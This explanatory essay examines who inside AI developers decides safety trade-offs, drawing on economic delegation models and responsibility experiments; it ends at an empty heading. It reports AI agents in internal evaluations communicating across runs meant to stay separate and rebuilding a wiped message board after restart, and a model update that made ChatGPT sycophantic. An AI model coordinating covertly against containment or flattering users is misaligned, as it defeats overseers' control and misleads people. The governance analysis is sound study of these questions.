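# Who decides on safety trade-offs inside AI developers: individual teams or senior review

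## What a safety trade-off is and who can decide it

A safety trade-off is a choice in which more safety requires giving up time, money or capability. AI developers often have to choose between going ahead now and spending more time on safety. Suppose a model is due for release next week. It has passed every safety test but one, in which it helped with dangerous requests more often than its predecessor did. The test is new, so the result could be noise. Another month of training might fix the problem, or might only show that there was no problem, and a competitor will probably release its own model in the meantime.

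Before anyone can decide on a safety trade-off, the company needs some understanding of who should decide. It may leave the choice to the group that built and tested the model, as a team-level decision that needs no approval from above. Or it may expect escalation, in which the team passes the decision, or just a warning, to someone with more authority. The decision right belongs to whoever has the recognized authority to make a given decision, and not to advisers, however senior they are. Formal authority can also differ from real authority, a distinction economists have modeled. If a chief executive signs whatever the safety team recommends, the chief executive has formal authority over releases, but the safety team has the real authority.

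### Decisions that nobody calls a release

The release of a new flagship model gets the most attention, and developers have built procedures around it. These include launch reviews, which are set procedures that a product or model must pass before release, and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time the model in the example is a week from release, such decisions have already determined how much anyone knows about it.

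Review can miss problems in small updates. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the behavior was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and the company launched the update. OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it, but later concluded that no launch is small.

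The written rules also take size into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but it treats derived models more lightly. If OpenAI fine-tunes or distills a model from one it has already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. A central safety group decides doubtful cases, but the team making the change will usually have to notice the doubt first.

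Internal use is harder to see from outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, and says that governance of such deployment appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by task, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks how developers have used a model in their own work. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the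 law nor the code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with public release, after which outside scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems. Internal use draws no such scrutiny, so if a team gives a model too much access to the company's own systems, only colleagues are likely to object.

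Letting a training run or a test continue is also a decision, though it hardly looks like one because the run goes on unless somebody stops it. There may be no launch date, meeting or document to sign, so a launch review will not catch it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the related point that AI agents, which are systems that act on standing instructions, keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Written rules cover some of these cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, makes acceptable risk a condition for continued development and internal use, but it covers internally deployed models only in some cases.

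### The ladder of decision-makers

The question about next week's model can come to rest at any of five levels:

1. The team that builds, tests or runs the system.
2. A central safety group that reviews the work of many teams.
3. Executives, usually the chief executive or a delegate.
4. The board of directors or one of its committees.
5. A body outside the company, such as an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator.

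Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes Claude, involves people at nearly every level. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. They afterwards report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. In some cases outside reviewers comment publicly. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release. For particular models, the Responsible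 Scaling Officer must approve the relevant decisions.

Whoever approves a release also has to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that protocols for go/no-go decisions were the strongest part of developers' rules on decision-making, but that the rules poorly defined who owns the risk. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners.

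### Advising, approving, stopping and restarting

Knowing where someone sits on the ladder is of little use without knowing what they may do. Advising means offering evidence or a recommendation that the decider may reject. Approving means giving permission that the work needs in order to go ahead. A stop right is the authority to halt a launch or experiment without anyone else's agreement. Restarting means lifting that halt.

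The power to approve a release and the power to stop one both let a person prevent it, but they lead to different outcomes when that person does nothing. If the safety group is too busy to look at next week's model, the model waits if it needs the group's approval, but ships if the group can only stop it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues stress the difference between recommending a stop and ordering one. Before a rocket launch, the controller asks every station, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket even if nobody else is persuaded. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker may pull the "andon cord" to stop the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and state that they are not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of them also develop tools for reviewing decisions, which is a possible conflict of interest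 when they recommend more review.

Different people can hold the four powers. At Toyota, workers on the line have the right to stop it, but that right does not let them approve a new car. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides (without the group if necessary), and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders have the least power. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

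Restarting work after a halt gets the least attention. If an executive can lift a halt an hour after an engineer calls it, the engineer's right to stop work guarantees only about an hour's pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, so work would resume by default. By contrast, when a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, development is to stay halted by default until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls the restart.

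Restarting an AI system badly can undo the benefit of stopping it. During OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, AI agents communicated across test runs that should have stayed separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

Teams may therefore make some safety decisions and senior reviewers others within the same company. A company may let any engineer halt a test, allow only a safety group to restart it, send flagship releases to the chief executive, and leave decisions about internal use to each team. Calling the whole company centralized or decentralized would hide most of these important differences.

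### The case for each side

The people who built a test with worrying results know how noisy it is and what the model's answers looked like, but a summary for executives will probably contain only a score and a sentence of caution. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had this kind of knowledge, but OpenAI gave more weight to measurements that turned out to miss the problem. Such judgment may matter more as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in notes on its policy that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

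Teams also decide quickly, and there are many decisions to make. No chief executive could carefully consider hundreds of them for each model. If every decision went to senior review, either work would stall or reviewers would start approving decisions without examining them. The second outcome seems worse, because the team may be less careful if it believes someone senior has checked.

A team sees mostly its own work. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. A team that tested only one of the changes could have done its job well and still missed this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. According to the patient-safety website PSNet (2005), one of the causes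 she identified was that knowledge was dispersed among silos within the organization, with a tendency toward secrecy inside each. Someone who sees the work of several teams can combine their findings, provided that the teams report them.

Senior reviewers may also feel less pressure from the deadline. A team that has worked toward a date for months wants to meet it, and that wish can influence subjective assessments. But seniority is a poor guide to independence. A chief executive answers to investors and watches competitors, and may feel more commercial pressure than an engineer. In the Challenger case, the decision did go to managers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Rosenbacke and colleagues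 therefore focus on incentives more than rank, and want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

### Wrong releases, wrong holds and how groups drift

A wrong release means shipping something unsafe. Users and third parties bear much of the harm, and some of it may be irreversible.

A wrong hold is a decision to hold back something safe. It delays the release, loses revenue and deprives people of benefits. The error is hard to detect because nobody sees how the release would have gone.

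Any arrangement that makes one of these errors rarer is likely to make the other more common, unless it also brings better information to the decision. Blame can also distort the balance. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who are too exposed to personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. It is also hard to tell beforehand which error is more likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the difficulty of deployment decisions to their uncertain downstream effects and the variety of possible release strategies.

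A group of careful people can also get worse at such decisions in two ways. The first is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because several people share the decision. In the example, the testers may assume that the safety group will object if the result is serious, while the safety group assumes that the testers would have told them if it were.

Normalization of deviance happens when people come to accept repeated departures from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. According to Columbia Magazine, the term comes from Vaughan, who found that NASA came to see a recurring problem with the shuttle's booster seals as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

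Each added level of review is another place where responsibility can diffuse. A team working alone may be more prone to drift from its original standard, because no outsider is there to remember it. These are only tendencies, and in Vaughan's case drift took hold even in an organization that had a clear decision structure and consistently followed it.

### Questions to put to every case

We can compare a shuttle launch with a chatbot update by asking four questions. One is who knew, including whether the people with the troubling evidence understood what it meant. Another is who could decide, both formally and in practice. Companies' accounts can be vague on this. In its explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" without naming a person or body.

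Another necessary question is who could have stopped the work, and whether they could have done so without having to persuade anyone first. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a right to stop work as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

It also matters what happened to the warning, which may never have left the team or may have reached someone who answered it, overrode it or did nothing. How the warning was treated is often better evidence of whether the decision was careful than the outcome, which can depend on luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues would check whether the decision-maker answered the warning in writing and whether the critic suffered for raising it. They would also count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of launches stopped.

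## Economic models of delegating a decision

Economists have long studied whether an organization does better when the people who know most about a decision make it, or when they report to a superior who decides. Their models leave out much of working life, such as fatigue, friendship and fear of the boss. But the models are exact about the drawbacks of each arrangement and the conditions under which they arise, so we can check whether a safety trade-off meets those conditions.

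### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against planning a whole economy from the center. He accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Central planners cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". At an AI developer, that would be the evaluator who knows how far to trust a test score.

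Hayek thought the person on the spot needs more than local knowledge, because they also have to fit each decision into what everyone else is doing. In a market, prices make this possible. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economize without needing to know why. A team inside a company has no such price from which to learn how much risk other teams have already taken on, so somebody has to tell it or decide on its behalf. The case for team-level decisions is therefore weaker inside a company than Hayek's argument about markets suggests. Hayek also leaves aside the possibility that the person on the spot wants something different from what the organization wants.

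### Formal authority without real control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled how a subordinate can have real authority over a decision that a superior has the formal authority to make. The two must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them, and they may prefer different ones. With effort, the superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project that suits them best. An uninformed superior does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, provided their interests are not too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that only the subordinate is informed.

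In this model, it is sensible for a superior who knows little about a proposal to rubber-stamp it. Rubber-stamping becomes more common as the superior takes on more subordinates, because each gets less attention. A chief executive who must approve hundreds of decisions may therefore control fewer of them than one who must approve ten, even though the rules give the first executive more power. Aghion and Tirole also show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time the superior should spend investigating before approving it. Senior approval of an AI model is therefore likely to involve less scrutiny when a competitor is about to release a similar one.

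The superior can respond by investigating more, but the more often the superior is informed, and so able to overrule the subordinate, the less the subordinate tries to find out. The subordinate gains from finding a good project mainly when the superior has not found a different one. He therefore works until the marginal cost of further effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and b is the subordinate's private benefit from the project he prefers.

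Suppose that b is 1 and that effort costs the subordinate e²/2, so his best choice is e = 1 − E. If the superior learns the facts 20% of the time, the subordinate learns them 80% of the time, and at least one of them is informed in 84% of cases. If the superior investigates harder and learns the facts 60% of the time, the subordinate learns them 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one is informed falls to 76%.

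The superior's extra investigation does the most harm to the superior's own payoff when the two agree closely. If the subordinate's favorite project is worth 90% as much to the superior as the superior's own favorite, the extra investigation lowers the superior's expected payoff from 0.78 to 0.74 of the best possible, even before counting the superior's time. If the subordinate's favorite is worth only 70% as much, the expected payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.71.

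Aghion and Tirole reach the odd conclusion that a well-run organization should always overload its managers. Subordinates know that a manager who has time to interfere will do so, but they can believe an overloaded manager who promises to leave them alone. Running a safety group on this principle would be rash, because the model concerns a search for good projects, where the main danger is that nobody looks hard enough. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behavior. A launch review can involve both. A team will probably run required tests more reliably if reviewers check that it has done so, but it has less reason to judge an ambiguous result carefully if reviewers will redo that judgment.

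Subordinates can also withhold information for fear of being overruled. In one version of the model, the subordinate has early information that would make the superior's investigation easier. He shares it only if their interests are close enough, because an informed superior might choose a different option. If the subordinate has the decision right, he can share the information without that risk. This is an argument for letting teams make decisions in safety work, where early doubts are often the most useful thing a team can report.

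Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them, that matter a lot to the subordinate, or on which they trust the subordinate, and to keep decisions that strongly affect other divisions. By these criteria, a team should choose its own test prompts, and senior management should decide on a flagship release. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts without asking and the superior can halt the work later at some loss. The superior will then intervene only when continuing would cause a greater loss than stopping. This arrangement may suit a training run better than a release of model weights, because a company can interrupt a run but cannot recall released weights.

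### What a biased report costs

A superior who keeps the decision has to rely on what the team reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegating the decision and found that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, gives formulas for a simple case, which we can restate as a decision about a release.

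Let x be the ideal breadth of the release, from 0 for a small closed trial to 1 for full public access. The team knows x, but the superior knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The superior wants a breadth of x, and the team wants x + b, where b is the team's bias toward releasing more widely. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual breadth and the one it wants.

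If the team decides, it chooses x + b, and the superior's loss is always b².

If the team reports and the superior decides, the team has a reason to exaggerate. The superior knows this and would discount a precise figure, so the team can credibly report only which of several ranges x lies in. The maximum number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With N ranges, the superior's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

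With b = 0.2, the team can send only two distinguishable messages, "x is below 0.1" and "x is above 0.1". The superior chooses a breadth of 0.05 after the first and 0.55 after the second. A team that knows x is 0.1 would like 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. Every team with a higher x prefers the broader release and says so. The team is honest, but its messages contain little information. The superior's expected loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 if the team decides.

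With a bias of b = 0.3, no message is credible, so the superior chooses 0.5. The superior's average loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.090 under delegation. Delegation gives the smaller loss only when the bias is below about 0.29.

| Team bias b | Distinguishable messages N | Loss if the team decides | Loss if the team reports | Loss if the team decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.0023 |
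| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

The last column comes from an older result that Ottaviani attributes to the economist Bengt Holmström. The superior announces a ceiling of 1 − b on the breadth of release and lets the team choose below it. The superior's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3 for biases up to 0.5, less than under either alternative. A safety framework can work this way if executives set the limits beforehand and teams decide within them.

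Dessein found that a superior who delegates but keeps a case-by-case veto is typically worse off than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because the superior cannot credibly promise not to use the veto, so the team proposes whatever will pass, and its proposals become less informative. A ceiling differs because the superior commits to it before the team has any information to withhold.

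These results depend on a decision with many gradations, so they need care when applied to a release. If the only choices are to ship or to hold, a team will recommend shipping whenever it would have shipped on its own authority. A superior who follows the recommendation gets the same outcome as under delegation, and one who expects to do better by ignoring it can do so. The superior therefore gains nothing by giving up the decision right, except perhaps the team's extra effort in Aghion and Tirole's model. Staged releases, usage limits and partial access add options between shipping and holding.

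In the formulas, the team also knows everything about x, whatever the superior does. *Informational control and organizational design* reports that the comparison reverses if the superior can limit how precisely the expert learns the facts. A less precisely informed expert has less room for manipulation, so communication can then beat delegation to a perfectly informed expert. Limiting what the expert learns is hard to recommend for safety testing, where the usual problem is that nobody knows enough.

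### When one error is far worse than the other

Under squared distance, a release that is 0.2 too broad is as bad as one that is 0.2 too narrow. This simplification is tolerable for most products but bad for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because excessive caution sacrifices some revenue and usefulness while excessive openness could kill people. Squared loss also limits how bad an outcome can be, since the loss on a scale from 0 to 1 can never exceed 1.

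Suppose, with the rest of the model unchanged, that the superior loses 20 times as much from a release that is too broad as from one that is too narrow by the same distance, while the team still judges its own losses symmetrically. A team biased toward breadth always errs in the direction that hurts the superior more, so the superior's loss from delegating rises to 20b². A superior who knows nothing can choose a cautious breadth of about 0.18 and lose 0.22 on average. Delegation is therefore better only if b is below about 0.11, compared with 0.29 before the change. At b = 0.2, where delegation was previously much better, the superior now loses 0.80 by delegating, more than three times the average loss from deciding without any information.

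In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) come close to concluding that decisions about catastrophic risks should be left to the expert rather than the superior, because in their model the superior is the biased one. The expert sees how far the organization should depart from its plan and wants to make exactly that change. The superior also wants the right response, but bears a cost of departing from the plan that rises with the square of the change. If the weight on that cost is 0.5, a superior who knew the ideal change was 9 would make a change of 6, and one who knew it was 0.9 would make a change of 0.6. The expert and the superior therefore disagree little in ordinary conditions but widely in extreme ones.

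The superior knows that the expert always wants a larger response and so discounts the expert's reports, which makes warnings least effective when they matter most. Deimen and Szalay then make extreme conditions more likely while holding the variance fixed. The loss from delegating stays the same, but if the superior's costs of adapting are high enough, the loss from relying on reports rises. Delegation then becomes more attractive as the tails get heavier.

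Deimen and Szalay's main illustration is the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which owned the drilling rights, had budgeted time and money for a planned procedure, and every change meant delay. Among other departures from expert advice, it used 6 centralizers, devices that keep a pipe in the middle of a well, instead of 16. Deimen and Szalay say they do not claim their model describes the case adequately. The model sets the loss from a wrong response equal to the square of the error, so it represents rare extreme conditions better than it represents an irreversible disaster.

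The two results differ because a different party wants to go ahead in each. A product team whose bonuses depend on the launch date resembles the biased team in the earlier calculation, and it should not decide alone when the outcome could be catastrophic. A group of safety evaluators whose chief executive would have to explain a delay to investors resembles the expert on the oil rig, and passing the decision up would give it to the more biased party.

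### Coordination between teams

The usual reason for deciding things centrally is that a large developer has many teams whose decisions have to fit together. A company also wants its units to adapt to their own conditions, but the more it coordinates them, the less each can adapt. Deimen and Szalay place their model in a line of research that includes Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), who asked whether top management or division managers should have authority given this trade-off.

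In a model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, two managers each know their own division's conditions. They can talk to each other and then decide separately, or report to headquarters, which decides for both. Managers who report to headquarters exaggerate to pull the joint plan toward their own needs. As coordination becomes more important, they become less candid with headquarters and more candid with each other, since each needs the other to predict their decision correctly. The model shows that decentralization can outperform centralization no matter how important coordination is, provided that the managers care enough about the company as a whole. According to Deimen and Szalay, a later model by Dessein and colleagues (2022) is less favorable to local control. It predicts that more volatile local conditions lead to more decentralized decisions only where units have little need to coordinate.

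The 2008 model assumes that managers know their decisions interact. The teams behind the GPT-4o update may not have known this about their changes, which may have caused sycophancy only in combination. Candid conversation between teams helps only if they know what to discuss, whereas a central safety group that tests the combined model could find an interaction that nobody had thought to mention. Central testing does not require a central decision, because the group could send its results to the teams and let them decide.

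### Two reviewers and two kinds of error

All these models concern people who want different things. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied honest mistakes instead. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one person's approval is enough. The model assumes that reviewers are fallible and equally skilled and that their errors are independent, as Csaszar (2012) explains in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*. A company in which a proposal must pass through three levels, ending with the chief executive, and any level can reject it, counts as a hierarchy of three.

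Suppose that one release in ten is unsafe. A reviewer approves a safe release with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. A safe release is worth 1, an unsafe one is worth −20, and one the company holds back is worth 0. With a single reviewer, the expected value of each proposed release is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.41.

If two reviewers must both approve, a safe release passes with probability 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.04, and the value rises to 0.65. If approval from either is enough, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.36, and the value falls to 0.17. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees, and the same arithmetic applies to a majority vote.

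| Rule | Wrong releases per 1,000 proposals | Wrong holds per 1,000 proposals | Expected value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Either of two may approve | 36 | 9 | 0.17 |
| Both of two must approve | 4 | 171 | 0.65 |
| Two of three must approve | 10 | 25 | 0.67 |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first 80% of the time | 17 | 106 | 0.46 |

Requiring both approvals prevents 16 wrong releases in every 1,000 proposals and causes 81 more wrong holds. It is therefore the better choice when the harm from an unsafe release is more than 81/16, or about 5, times the value of a safe one. Below that ratio, letting either reviewer approve is better. In this example, a single reviewer is never the best of the three arrangements, though one reviewer takes less time than two.

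Requiring all three reviewers to agree lowers the value to 0.64, because the harm from additional wrong holds outweighs the benefit of stopping the few remaining wrong releases. The third approval becomes worthwhile only when the loss from an unsafe release exceeds about 23. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers does slightly better than unanimity between two, since the other two can outvote one mistaken objection. However, it lets through more than twice as many unsafe releases, so a modestly larger loss from each would reverse the ranking. If that loss exceeds about 180, no rule for combining two such reviewers' opinions is reliable enough, and the company should hold everything back unless it can find better reviewers or add more.

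The gain also depends on the reviewers making separate judgments. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in 80% of cases and reviews independently in the rest. The value is then 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.65, or about 0.46. Four-fifths of the benefit is lost, even though two reviewers still sign every release.

A second reviewer may copy the first for reasons other than laziness. Both may read the same summary, rely on the same benchmark or have trained under the same manager. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people take less care when somebody else shares a decision. The second reviewer may also see little need to check, because once the first has removed most of the unsafe proposals, only about 2.4% of the remainder are unsafe, and approving them all without looking would be right about 98 times out of 100.

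The second reviewer's objections will also tend to look mistaken. In the example, when the first reviewer approves and the second objects, the release is safe about five times out of six. The objection is still worth following because an unsafe release causes a loss of 20. But a manager who judged reviewers by how often their objections proved right would soon teach them to stop objecting. It would be fairer to judge them by the losses they prevented, although a company rarely learns which of its held releases were unsafe.

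A second reviewer can still help if both reviewers become somewhat less careful, provided their mistakes remain independent. If each passed 40% of unsafe releases, twice the original rate, while still passing 90% of safe ones, requiring both approvals would be worth about as much as having one careful reviewer. If they were any less careful than that, adding the second reviewer would do more harm than good.

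Csaszar mentions that Procter & Gamble often reviewed a new product proposal more than 40 times before it reached the chief executive. If 40 independent reviewers each passed 90% of good proposals, fewer than 2% of good proposals would reach the chief executive. A company that still launches products this way probably has reviewers who mostly follow one another, or who suggest changes instead of rejecting proposals.

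### A test on mutual funds

Few organizations keep records of the good options they rejected, so it is hard to check whether they behave this way in practice. Csaszar studied mutual funds, which are an exception because they must regularly disclose the stocks they hold. The data covered 153,457 decisions to buy by 609 American funds over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into 324 with one manager, 233 whose managers decided together by consensus, and 52 whose managers each bought stocks independently.

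A fund made a commission error, the counterpart of a wrong release, when it bought a stock that later earned less than the average of the stocks it could have bought. It made an omission error, the counterpart of a wrong hold, when it passed over one that earned more than that average. Because funds choose from different sets of stocks, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size drawn from its own set. Csaszar expressed each fund's errors as standardized scores that also accounted for how large the errors were.

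The results matched the predictions of Sah and Stiglitz. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for consensus funds. Their omission scores were 0.15 to 0.17 lower, depending on which other factors Csaszar controlled for, and their commission scores were 0.15 to 0.18 higher. Funds with one manager fell in between, though their differences from consensus funds were not statistically significant.

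These effects are modest, since structure and all the control variables together explained less than 3% of the variation in either kind of error. But stock returns are close to random, so any measurable difference is notable. Structure made no measurable difference to decisions to sell, which fund managers told Csaszar they treat as semi-automatic. This fits the theory, since a rule about who must agree can have little effect on a decision that nobody deliberates over.

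The test has weaknesses. Csaszar did not assign the structures, and cautious people may prefer to work by consensus. Morningstar's descriptions were written after the trades, although funds rarely changed their structure. Csaszar assumed consensus when a description named several managers but did not explain how they worked together.

The total error was about the same under all three structures. Consensus reduced bad purchases and increased missed opportunities by a similar amount, so it made the funds more cautious but no better at telling good stocks from bad. The two errors cost a fund the same, so the choice of structure hardly affects its returns. An AI developer that fears a wrong release far more than a wrong hold would benefit from that caution even if its reviewers judged no better than its teams. It would find the benefit much harder to confirm, however, because it can't observe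 what a withheld release would have done, whereas a fund can look up the price of a stock it never bought.

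## Experiments on responsibility in shared and delegated decisions

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people take less care when they share a decision, and who gets the blame when one person delegates a decision to another. Most of their participants have been students.

### Bystanders who wait for one another

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which 72 New York University students, each alone in a room, joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his microphone cut out after about two minutes. The students could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

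Of the 13 students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice stopped, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, so reviewers who take less care because a colleague will also look may not notice that they are doing so.

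The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages above, the chance of help before the voice stopped is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly offset each person's lower willingness to help, but not the delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, compared with nobody in the largest group. Before a launch with a fixed date, a similar delay in raising a concern could matter as much as nobody raising it.

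*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 estimates from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present. The effect was modest, and it was weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognize those sooner. *The Psychologist* reported an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who were with others. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. An odd score on a new test a week before a release is more like the case of the small man, because the danger is less obvious.

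Outside the laboratory, someone usually intervenes. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%. But on average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

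This is compatible with Darley and Latané's result, since a crowd can be helpful even if each member is reluctant. But a street fight is obvious, and everyone can see whether anybody has acted. In a company, few people may know about a worrying test result, and those who do can't easily tell whether a colleague has reported it. The footage is more encouraging about stop rights, which need only one willing person, than about warnings that somebody senior must first accept.

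### When one refusal changes nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied groups in which any one member could cause the harm. They offered 252 people, mainly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy mice. Participants learned afterwards that these were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died. Of the 124 people who decided alone, each about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, simultaneously and without talking. If even one member took the €10, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every mouse died.

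Every mouse died mainly because the rule let any one member kill the whole group's mice, and diffusion of responsibility contributed little. If group members had been exactly as willing to kill as people deciding alone, 54% of whom refused, a group of eight would still have spared its mice less than 1% of the time (0.54⁸). The rule resembles letting any one reviewer approve a release.

The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% needs a psychological explanation, and Falk and colleagues offer a simple one. Someone who refuses gives up €10 for certain, but saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If the chance of that is p and the mice's lives are worth c to this person, refusing is worthwhile only when pc is more than €10. If p is one in four, for example, the mice must be worth more than €40. As this reasoning predicts, participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the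 money more often. However, about 18% of those who were certain it would not matter still refused.

Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped to hide Enron's losses, as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another CFO. Fastow added that this did not excuse him. Companies can make the same argument about each other, as when an AI developer expects a competitor to release a similar model.

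A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, if even one person kept the money, the charity lost the group's whole €120 donation. In one version, group members chose in turn, knowing the earlier choices. Everyone in the groups and most of those deciding alone then played a second round they had not expected.

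| How people decided | Kept the money, first round | Kept the money, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | about 40% |
| In groups of eight, simultaneously | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups of eight, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First in line when choosing in turn | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The overall figures for people choosing in turn make their behaviour look worse than it was, because they include people who chose after somebody had already destroyed the donation. Keeping the money then did no further harm, and about 95% kept it. While the donation was still intact, only 32% kept the money, slightly fewer than among people deciding alone, but that figure rose to 51% in the second round. People in a chain seem to behave about as well as individuals while they believe that the outcome depends on them, but repeated disappointment can weaken that belief. A reviewer whose objections have never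 stopped anything is in a similar position.

These results support requiring every reviewer to approve a release. When one refusal is certain to stop the release, reviewers can't excuse their approval by saying that someone else would have approved it anyway. They can still assume that someone else will catch the problem, and this excuse may even become more tempting because each reviewer knows that several others could object. This can lead a second reviewer to merely copy the first.

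### Who gets the blame after a handover

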